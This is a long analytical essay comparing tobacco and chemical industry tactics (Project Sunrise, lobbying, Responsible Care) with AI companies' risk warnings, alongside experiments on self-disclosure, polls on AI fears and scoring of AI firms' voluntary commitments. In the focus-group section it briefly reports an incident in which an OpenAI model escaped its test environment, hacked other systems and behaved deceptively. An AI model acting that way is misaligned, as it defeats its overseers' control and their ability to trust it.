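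Philip Morris also wanted a better reputation. Its executives spoke of "societal alignment", meaning that the company should behave as the public expected a responsible tobacco company to behave. It spent $250 million on advertising to improve its image, and in 2001 it announced that its parent company would change its name to Altria. R.J. Reynolds, its main US competitor, was still comparing nicotine to caffeine and chocolate, which made Philip Morris look better.

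The company's new public position only partly matched what it believed privately. Its scientists thought that nicotine was only one cause of addiction, along with a smoker's personality, friends and surroundings. In 1996 an internal paper concluded that calling nicotine addictive "may be good public health" but did not appear to be "good science". In 2005 a team of company scientists estimated that nicotine alone could make between 2 and 50 percent of its users dependent.

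Elias and colleagues argue that the simpler public account suited a company that wanted to sell new nicotine products. If nicotine is the whole problem, a cleaner way of taking it sounds like the answer, and people may pay less attention to advertising, prices and smoking bans. The company's own researchers had partly attributed California's low smoking rate to such measures. Elias and colleagues' reading of the company's motives is plausible, but the archive contains little on its addiction research after 2006, and much of the marketing they criticise came later.

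### Project Sunrise

While its public position on addiction was changing, Philip Morris was planning to weaken its critics through Project Sunrise, which it began in 1995 and meant to continue until 2006. McDaniel, Smith and Malone (2006), in *Philip Morris's Project Sunrise*, pieced the plan together from about 600 internal documents. One part, which the company called "Fair Play", is among the best-documented attempts by any company to co-opt its critics.

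The planners thought that anti-smoking groups drew their strength from money, public trust and unity. Joshua Slavitt, who managed policy issues for the company, proposed to attack all of these. He wanted to build relationships with moderate groups "to exacerbate conflicts within the movement and define extremists", according to the planning papers that TobaccoTactics quotes in *Project Sunrise*. The plan worked like this:

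1. Consultants would build a database of anti-smoking groups, covering their leaders, funders, budgets and priorities, and the company would use it to rank the groups from "moderate" to "extreme".
2. The company would offer moderate groups money or a partnership, preferably on laws to stop children buying cigarettes. It could also support anti-smoking scientists' work on other subjects, and give to charities that local politicians and activists cared about.
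3. It would describe groups that refused to cooperate as "prohibitionists", and collect quotations from them to use against them.
4. It would encourage friendly legislators to investigate how anti-smoking programmes spent public money, and try to steer that money towards programmes that did the industry less harm.

Slavitt expected Philip Morris to gain whether or not a group accepted its offer. If the group accepted, the company could advertise the partnership. If it declined, the company could "question the true agenda of tobacco control advocates". An offer could also start a quarrel between groups that wanted to work with the company and groups that didn't, and take up time they would otherwise spend on legislation.

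McDaniel, Smith and Malone found no document that defines "moderate". They infer that the company meant groups that taught children not to smoke and left the industry alone. Groups that criticised the industry, or wanted to make smoking socially unacceptable, would probably have counted as extreme.

Between 1997 and 1999, the company's consultants monitored anti-smoking groups' publications, websites, press conferences and mailing lists, and its staff put the results into a searchable database called "Common Ground".

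Philip Morris's attempts to find allies had mixed results. In 1999 its regional staff approached local offices of the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society. At least one office, in Ohio, turned them away, though staff reported that others were willing to talk. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a major funder of anti-smoking work, refused to meet them. The national office of 4-H, a youth organisation, accepted money for an anti-smoking programme in 1998, but many of its state and local clubs rejected the programme under pressure from anti-smoking groups. Philip Morris staff concluded that they should approach local branches first, because this would make it "harder for our critics to detect and sabotage" the effort.

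A later case shows how Philip Morris's money could affect what a partner taught. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017) describes how, in 2000, the company discussed funding a course to help teenagers stop smoking, run by the Caron Foundation, an addiction treatment centre in Pennsylvania. Caron chose an American Lung Association course, but the association withheld its approval when it learned who was paying. Philip Morris's head of youth smoking prevention then apparently raised concerns about how such courses portrayed the industry. Caron compared several courses' portrayals and offered to remove critical material from one course. The Philip Morris executive replied that she wasn't asking for changes and only wanted a course that worked. Caron still ended up with a course that contained no criticism of the industry, which it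 taught in 53 schools with $300,700 from Philip Morris. This may not have been part of Project Sunrise, since the documents that name the plan stop in 2000, but it followed the same approach.

There is less evidence for the more aggressive parts. A congressman gave Philip Morris copies of his letters asking the tax authorities to investigate two health charities, and a smokers' rights group set up for the company sued a cancer institute over its lobbying. McDaniel, Smith and Malone also found draft opinion articles attacking anti-smoking groups, apparently written by the company, but found no evidence that any newspaper had printed them.

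The company's polls found that the share of Americans who viewed it favourably rose from 23 percent in 1999 to 39 percent in 2000, and from 19 to 45 percent among people aged 18 to 34. Nobody can say how much of this was due to Project Sunrise, because the company was spending heavily on advertising at the same time. Dorfman and colleagues report that the image campaign worked mainly on the few people who had no opinion of the company, and hardened the views of the many who already disliked it.

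Critics who know about such a strategy can refuse together. In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) turned down a proposal to work with a foundation that Philip Morris International, by then a separate company, was funding to end smoking. *Public health round-up* reports that the WHO also urged governments and health groups to refuse. Refusing together prevents a company from winning over one group at a time, but the groups also give up whatever a genuine partnership might have achieved.

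### Asking for regulation

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines, claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. Shortly afterwards, Philip Morris announced that it wanted the FDA to regulate tobacco after all.

Some of its staff had similar ideas while the case was still in court. A 1999 internal presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unanswered scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*.

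*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) draws on about 3,000 documents to examine why the company changed its mind and supported regulation. Steve Parrish, its senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board that supporting regulation would help people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate business. The company also thought regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a future Democratic one.

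Staff then tested explanations to give the public. In 12 focus groups, people found it easier to believe that regulation would be good for business than that the company had acted on moral grounds, so the company talked about stability and predictability. In a March 2001 poll, half of adults had an unfavourable view of the company. That fell to 35 percent when respondents learned that it supported FDA regulation. The poll measured an immediate reaction, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

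The company called for "tough" but "reasonable" regulation. In practice, this meant that

- the FDA could not remove nicotine entirely or make cigarettes taste unappealing;
- warnings would take up a quarter of the pack and contain no pictures;
- companies could go on calling cigarettes "light";
- a federal rule that protected manufacturers from some lawsuits under state law would stay in place.

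When a senator's staff drafted a bill that would have ended this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would do "everything in our power to kill this bill".

Philip Morris was less open about the bills it liked. Parrish told The Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with one bill and did not back it. Yet the company's public relations firm appears to have written talking points, an opinion article and answers to journalists' questions for the bill's sponsor. Opposition from other tobacco companies helped by making the bill look less like a favour to the industry. A Philip Morris lawyer told a congressman it was "actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed".

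Philip Morris's polling also favoured its own position. Pollsters first made voters choose between no further regulation and regulating tobacco nearly out of existence. They then described a compromise close to what the company wanted and asked whether it was acceptable. Seventy percent said yes. The company used figures like this to persuade members of both parties that limited regulation was the sensible middle course.

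In 2004 Philip Morris and several health groups, including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, supported the same bill to let the FDA regulate tobacco. After it failed, a Philip Morris executive said publicly that the company had "partnered" with the health groups, which wrote to demand that it stop calling itself their partner. McDaniel and Malone suspected that the company had backed the bill knowing it would not pass. That seems less likely in hindsight, because Philip Morris kept supporting FDA regulation until Congress approved it in 2009. The law banned the word "light" on packs and called for large picture warnings, both of which the company had opposed. But it also barred the FDA from requiring the complete removal of nicotine, as the company had wanted. Philip Morris supported regulation out of self-interest, but health groups still got much of what they had asked for.

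### Warning labels abroad

Another group of critics got less from the company. In the 1980s, activists who owned shares in tobacco companies began campaigning for health warnings on cigarettes sold in poor countries, many of which did not require them. They proposed resolutions at annual meetings and tried to win over large investors. According to SourceWatch's *Shareholder actions against the tobacco industry*, their resolution got more votes than any earlier proposal management had opposed.

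*Making big tobacco give in* (Wander and Malone, 2006) uses company documents to reconstruct Philip Morris's response to activists. After resisting for 11 years, the company suddenly announced its own labelling plan. The activists celebrated, while the company's president said privately that it would give up little and gain more than its share of the benefits. According to California Healthline's summary of the research, the labels did not deter smoking, and many smokers in some countries found them confusing or could not read them.

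The activists had asked for labels and got them, so the company could truthfully say it had met their demand. If they had asked for warnings in the local language, or for evidence that smokers understood the warnings, the demand would have been harder to meet.

### Responsible Care

Chemical companies faced a similar loss of trust in the 1980s. The worst of several accidents was a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so even a careful manufacturer could suffer for a competitor's accident.

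The industry's US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Nash points out that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

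The codes required each company to have a programme to reduce waste, for instance, but the company chose its own target, much as AI companies choose their own risk thresholds. Each company also assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had.

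Some economists thought a programme of this kind could work because members would learn from one another and peer pressure would embarrass the worst of them into improving. Others expected polluters to join for the reputation and then do little. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested these views with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

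The researchers used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database in which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they did not simply add up the pounds. They divided the weight of each chemical by the amount that a company could spill before it had to tell the authorities:

plant's weighted emissions = sum over chemicals of (pounds emitted ÷ reportable spill in pounds)

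A pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common disinfectant, because those are the amounts at which a spill of each must be reported. King and Lenox then estimated how much each plant would normally emit given its size and part of the industry, and measured how far above or below that figure it was. This let them compare a large plant with a small one, or a maker of fibres with a maker of industrial gases.

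They found that dirtier companies were more likely than others in their line of business to be members of the programme. Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but in the main comparisons members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. One possible explanation is that membership shielded companies from pressure, which then fell on non-members.

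The evidence that the programme made members worse is not strong. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test depended on companies joining or leaving the programme, and few did during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster. They did not test whether it reduced accidents or helped members prepare for emergencies.

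King and Lenox contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies police their own safety. Another researcher had judged the institute a success. It had fewer members, they competed less with one another, and a government regulator could punish those that ignored it. They concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who might be regulators, independent auditors, journalists or campaign groups.

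Outsiders can be informed only if there is something to measure. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report the same emissions in the same way. No law yet makes AI companies publish a standard measure of how dangerous their models are or how well their safeguards work. Anyone repeating the study for AI could easily list the companies with safety frameworks, but would struggle to show that their models were safer than other companies' models.

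### What archives can show

Internal documents are unusually good evidence of what a company intended. Philip Morris's show that managers planned to divide their opponents, and several record what staff did next. Without these documents, the company's offers to health groups might have looked like a clumsy attempt to make peace, and its critics might have seemed paranoid.

The memos are much weaker evidence of whether the tactics worked. Staff who write plans have a reason to promise their bosses impressive results. To know how much Project Sunrise weakened the anti-smoking movement, we would need to know what the movement would have achieved without it, which the memos can't show. The Responsible Care study has the opposite weakness, because it measured companies' emissions but could not show whether managers had joined to improve or to hide poor performance.

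The archive is also incomplete, partly because companies have withheld many documents as confidential communications with their lawyers. From 1998 on, executives knew that outsiders might one day read what they wrote, so they may have put less in writing. Most of the tobacco research described here comes from one centre at the University of California, San Francisco, whose researchers openly want stricter tobacco control. They may read the documents less charitably than others would, but the most damaging passages are in the company's own words.

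### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In 2000, under heavy legal pressure, Philip Morris admitted a harm that scientists had already established. The US surgeon general had declared nicotine addictive in 1988. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023, before any such catastrophe had occurred and without a court case forcing them to. Unlike Philip Morris's admission, their acknowledgment gave critics support on a question that experts still disputed. The tobacco documents show why Philip Morris's executives spoke up, but they are not evidence of why the three AI executives did.

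The legal benefit of warning is different too. Philip Morris hoped that smokers who had been warned would find it hard to sue. That reasoning might apply to an investor who buys Anthropic's shares after reading its warnings about existential risk. It hardly applies to people who die in a pandemic someone started with an AI model's help, since they never chose to take the risk. An earlier warning could even help a lawsuit over their deaths, because it would show that the company knew of the danger.

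Philip Morris also had to look for common ground with its critics. It settled on opposing youth smoking, because most anti-smoking groups wanted its adult customers to quit as well. Its decades of denial may be why its image campaign did so badly with people who already disliked it. An AI company that warns of catastrophe has no such history, and it has common ground with many of its critics from the start.

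Some of the tobacco company's methods would work just as well for a company that had always been honest. A frontier developer could call for regulation in public while its lobbyists tried to weaken specific bills, or promote a partnership with one critic to make the others look unreasonable. Watchdogs can check for this without knowing whether the company's warnings are sincere. They can compare its public statements about a bill with the amendments its lobbyists request, and ask its partners what they had to agree to.

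## Experiments on how people react when a company admits a danger

Philip Morris's files can't show how much its admission about addiction changed anyone's mind. Experimenters can measure such effects by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. If one group reads that a company revealed a fault, another reads that a journalist did, and nothing else differs, any consistent gap between the groups' opinions comes from who revealed it.

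Most of this research is about "stealing thunder", or disclosing bad news about yourself before someone else does. It began with mock trials and later extended to companies. Nearly all of it deals with things that have already gone wrong, so applying it to a warning about a catastrophe that may never happen takes some care.

### Mock trials

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave 257 college students one of three versions of a criminal assault trial. In one version, a damaging fact about the defendant never came up. In another, the prosecutor revealed it. In the third, the defence lawyer mentioned it first and the prosecutor then repeated it. In a second study, 148 students heard a civil negligence case in which either the opposing lawyer or the plaintiff's main witness disclosed a damaging fact about that witness.

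In both studies, the fact did significantly less harm when the side it hurt disclosed it. The researchers' analysis suggested that the disclosure made that side more credible, and that this credibility affected the verdicts. Dolnik, Case and Williams later found in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* that the tactic worked on mock jurors even when the person disclosing the bad news did nothing to play it down.

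These experiments compare how people react when someone admits a problem with how they react when someone else exposes it. The results give a lawyer a reason to disclose something the other side is about to reveal anyway, but not something that would otherwise stay secret.

### Companies that break their own bad news

In 2005, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to organisations in crisis. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) count their study among several in which people thought better of a wrongdoer who came forward than of one whom somebody else exposed.

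Later experiments suggest that the benefit depends a good deal on the company's reputation. Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the blow*, ran three experiments in which either a company or a third party disclosed the same negative information. People trusted the company more, rated it more highly and were more likely to choose it when it had made the disclosure itself, but only if it already had a poor reputation; for well-regarded companies, the source made no difference. Perhaps people expect a disreputable company to hide things, so its candour surprises them. If the same holds for AI, the companies that the public trusts least have the most to gain from admitting a danger.

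The type of crisis seems to matter too. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018) tested how 180 Dutch participants reacted to a company whose product had done harm or one that had behaved immorally. Self-disclosure protected people's trust in the brand after the moral failure but brought no advantage when the product was at fault.

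In *Weathering the crisis*, Lee (2016) found that the benefit of stealing thunder disappeared when participants were explicitly aware that the company's message was meant to persuade them. A critic may therefore be able to cancel the goodwill that a company earns from an admission by pointing out what the company stands to gain. AI companies do this to one another, as when Sam Altman called a warning by Dario Amodei "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

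Lee also found that people strongly attached to the brand responded better to its self-disclosure than people weakly attached to it. This seems to conflict with Fennis and Stroebe's result, since people attached to a brand presumably think well of it. Both findings may be right, because attachment and reputation are different, but it would be unwise to use either to predict how a particular AI company would fare.

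### Explaining a confession and acting on it

Companies that warn about AI usually say why they are speaking up. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested whether such explanations help. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about Brian Wallace, a politician who had spoken out against corruption before his team accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned of the donation from an oversight committee and the rest from Brian. In some versions Brian added that he was confessing because he didn't want to break the public's trust, or described the investigation that had uncovered the donation. Every version mentioned that he had returned the money.

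The students rated him from 1 to 9:

| How students learned of the donation | Trustworthiness | Credibility | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee revealed it | 3.76 | 4.34 | 4.66 |
| Brian confessed | 4.75 | 4.90 | 5.40 |
| Brian confessed and said why | 5.63 | 5.75 | 6.24 |
| Brian confessed and said how he found out | 5.73 | 5.66 | 6.08 |
| Brian confessed and said both | 5.58 | 5.69 | 6.08 |

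A plain confession raised ratings of Brian's trustworthiness by about one point, and explaining why he was confessing raised them by nearly one more. Giving both explanations was no better than giving one.

The researchers ran five more experiments, some of them about a doctor whose patient had suffered complications after poor care. Not every experiment showed a benefit from each kind of explanation, so they pooled all six, with 1,573 participants. In the pooled data, explanations still made the person seem more trustworthy and, more weakly, more credible, but no longer more expert.

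Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues conclude that giving a reason roughly doubled the gain in trustworthiness from confessing. They report the same effect size for each step, r = 0.13, where 0 means no effect and 0.1 is conventionally small. The figure for giving a reason is probably a mistake, because their test statistic is 6.97 for confessing and 3.61 for giving a reason. With groups of similar size, this implies that the reason added only about half as much as the confession did.

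Brian's explanations helped him whether or not he made amends, but the same may not be true for companies. Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, first asked 286 Koreans what they thought of companies that disclose their own crises. Some were cynical about all corporations and saw the tactic as selfish. The researchers then ran an experiment with 426 people, varying who broke the news, how openly the company communicated and whether it followed up well or badly. Self-disclosure improved people's ethical judgement of the company overall, but it improved credibility and word of mouth only when the company also followed up well.

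Researchers tell participants in an experiment whether the follow-up was good, but nobody does this for the public when a company makes a promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait. A watchdog that found out whether the company kept its promise could affect how much credit the company gets for its warnings.

### When conduct contradicts the promise

A company that breaks a promise to behave well is in a different position from one that confesses. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) studied how consumers judge companies whose conduct conflicts with their stated standards of social responsibility. In their first study, the company's statement came either before or after the conduct that contradicted it.

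The contradiction made the company look hypocritical in either order, but more so when the virtuous statement came first. This led consumers to think the company was less responsible and to like it less. The statement could even do the company more harm than good.

Frontier developers generally publish their warnings and promises before the conduct that watchdogs check, and consumers judged that order more harshly. This harsher judgment is some evidence for the models in which companies stay silent because they fear the consequences of breaking a promise.

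In two further studies, Wagner and colleagues looked at how a company can protect itself from seeming hypocritical. More abstract wording reduced the risk when a company made its statement before acting. This gives AI companies a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague, besides the difficulty of predicting what future models will do. Inoculation also reduced perceived hypocrisy, whether the statement or the conduct came first. In research on persuasion, inoculation usually means exposing people to a mild form of a criticism in advance so that the full version affects them less. An AI company might do this by saying from the start that competition could force it to revise its promises. Watchdogs could still prove that it had retreated, but fewer people might hold it against the company.

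Research on *stealing thunder* suggests that candour makes a company more believable. *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* reports six studies in which people read a company's claims about its social responsibility alongside conflicting news. The conflict made the company seem hypocritical, and a highly credible company was more vulnerable to the backlash. Together, these findings suggest that an AI company could win trust by warning of a danger, then lose more of it than a less trusted rival would if caught breaking a safety promise. Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence in one experiment.

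### From past misdeeds to future harm

Brian confesses to something he has already done, whereas an AI executive who warns of extinction is making a forecast. Listeners have to decide whether to believe the forecast before they can credit the executive for candour. The executive also admits no wrongdoing, though some listeners may conclude that it is wrong to build a technology you consider so dangerous.

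It is also unclear whose disclosure the AI companies could have preempted by admitting the danger. In the experiments, a committee or a journalist is ready to reveal the same fact. Independent scientists also signed the 2023 extinction statement, so the executives were joining a warning that outsiders were giving too. But nobody could have proved the executives wrong if they had denied the danger. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that denial may serve an accused person better than confession when the accusation is weak. They also cite research in which people found confessors more credible when the secret was unlikely to come out otherwise. By that reasoning, an executive who could easily have stayed quiet should gain more trust by speaking up than Philip Morris did in 2000.

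*Proactive Self-Disclosure of Threats* (Kim, 2012) reports the experiment closest to a warning about future harm. In it, 142 adults read statements that companies had supposedly posted on Facebook about problems such as a potential health risk. Each participant saw a voluntary disclosure, one made in response to other parties, and one that the company was obliged to make. Participants rated the company that volunteered the information as more transparent and more credible than the others. They also thought the problem was less severe when disclosure was voluntary than when it was compulsory.

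If AI warnings work the same way, a company could become more trusted while making the danger seem smaller, which would be bad for critics who want the public to demand action. But Lee found that stealing thunder didn't affect how severe people thought a crisis was. Kim's effect also came from one sample and a comparison of voluntary with compulsory disclosure, so it can't show whether a voluntary warning leaves people calmer than no warning.

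Whether a disclosure is voluntary or compulsory could still matter as regulation grows. Amodei's essays are voluntary, but the risk factors in Anthropic's filing to investors and the reports required by SB 53 are compulsory. In Kim's experiment, people gave companies no more credit for compulsory disclosures than for ones made in response to others. A law that makes every large developer disclose its risks might therefore give the public more information while reducing how much any one company's reputation gains from being frank.

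I would expect the hypocrisy findings to carry over better than the stealing-thunder ones.

A company can break a promise about AI in the same way as one about pollution, and in both cases the audience is judging something the company has already done.

### Headlines about extinction

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk is a distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which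 makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone.

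Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P value corrects for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

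| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
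| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms would have fallen, but only one did. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower by 0.42 points out of 10, and the adjusted P value only just missed the usual cutoff for significance. They also rated immediate harms as more likely, by 0.36 points, but the evidence for this was much weaker after adjustment.

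Study 3 deserves more weight because it had a larger sample and each participant rated every kind of outcome instead of one chosen at random. It found no fall in perceived impact, but a rough calculation from the effect and its P value gives a range from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a small fall is possible. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Even people who had read about extinction remained more worried about immediate harms.

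The experiments tested headlines, not warnings from AI companies, so they can't show whether an executive's warning draws attention away from the executive's own company. They also measured opinions just after people had read a few lines of text. Critics who worry about distraction are often thinking of legislators and journalists, who have limited time and might focus on extinction instead of biased software, and a survey of the public can't show whether they do.

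### Messages that quote AI executives

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read an AI company's warning about its own technology and compared them with people who didn't. The closest test, which is less rigorous, is a set of focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions to arguments about AI risk as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds.

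In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and the danger, which had sounded like conjecture in the first round, now seemed real.

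Other parts of the script also changed between the rounds. For example, it now acknowledged that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Because there was no control group, the improvement can't be attributed to the incident alone. Still, the result suggests that watchdogs may persuade more people by documenting what a model has done than by quoting what its maker fears. Participants in the first round also supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules may not depend on the executives' warnings.

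*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,610 people used an AI system that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Some saw no label. Others saw a label saying only that the system was an AI, a label disclosing the sycophancy, or a label that also described the effects of sycophancy.

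The two labels that mentioned sycophancy lowered people's moral trust in the system by a small amount, 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and their trust in its performance by 0.11. They had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. The label that said only that the system was an AI made no detectable difference. These were product labels, not public statements by the maker, and the danger was far milder than extinction. Still, the results suggest that people can accept a warning about an AI system and continue to be influenced by it.

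### Whether people believe the warnings

Polls suggest that many Americans share the executives' fears. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most respondents believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which may describe the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. This broadly fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about nearer dangers.

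People can believe AI is dangerous without believing the companies that warn about it. They may have learned to fear AI from the news, a scientist or a film, and the Engagious participants readily brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The September polls followed prominent warnings by Altman and Amodei, but also the Hugging Face incident. Without comparable groups who had missed the warnings, the polls can't show how much the executives changed anyone's mind.

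Americans doubt the companies' motives. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Seventy-eight percent said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and 71 percent said they wanted to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49 percent must have said yes to both. The poll had 2,064 respondents and a margin of error of 2.7 points. It asked about companies promoting AI, not warning about it, but people who already suspect a grab for power may hear a warning as part of it. Lee's experiment suggests that a warning heard that way would do the company little good.

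The public's suspicion could work in critics' favour, because people who trust AI companies tend to want fewer restrictions on them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a nationally representative American survey from 2023, which asked about measures ranging from slowing AI development to banning some systems. People who saw more risk in AI, or trusted the government more, supported regulation more strongly. A company's warning could therefore increase support for regulation by making AI seem more dangerous, but reduce it by making the company seem more trustworthy. The survey can't show whether trust causes people to oppose restrictions, since enthusiasm for technology might explain both.

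So far, there is little sign that the warnings have lulled the public. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that in October, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

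## Scoring companies against their own promises

Few people will read a company's safety framework, let alone check whether the company follows it. Some researchers and campaigners do check, and they publish the result as a percentage or letter grade that journalists and legislators can easily quote. How much the score proves depends on what the scorers counted and what evidence they could get.

### Turning a promise into a number

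*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. All accepted essentially the same eight commitments, which the researchers split into 30 yes-or-no indicators using the commitments' own wording.

In one commitment, for example, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Each of these became an indicator. A company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it had such a team and had published evidence that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it.

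The scoring went like this:

1. The researchers collected documents that each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.
2. Two of them separately answered all 30 questions for all 16 companies, which made 480 judgments. They gave a source and a quotation for each.
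3. When the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled it.
4. Each "yes" earned one point, and a company's score was its share of the 30 points.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 76 percent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises. No one had specified what a company must do to "protect children", so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

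The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. OpenAI led Anthropic by one point, so a single different scoring judgment could have tied them. Apple came last with four points, or 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Eight companies automatically received all four points for labelling AI-made content because they had no models that produced images or sound. Palantir also automatically received three points for protecting model weights, because the researchers did not think it built frontier models. Apart from these 35 points, companies earned 221 of a possible 445, or just under 50 percent.

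### The weakest score, and what a zero means

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. This commitment had three indicators: whether a company had described how it kept the weights secure, whether it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and whether it let only those who needed the weights for their work get at them. Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 judgments, and the average score was 17 percent:

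0.17 × 48 ≈ 8

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two indicators each, and Amazon and Google met one each. The other 11 companies met none. (The paper also gives an average of 23 percent, which includes Palantir's three free points and so works out at 11 out of 48.)

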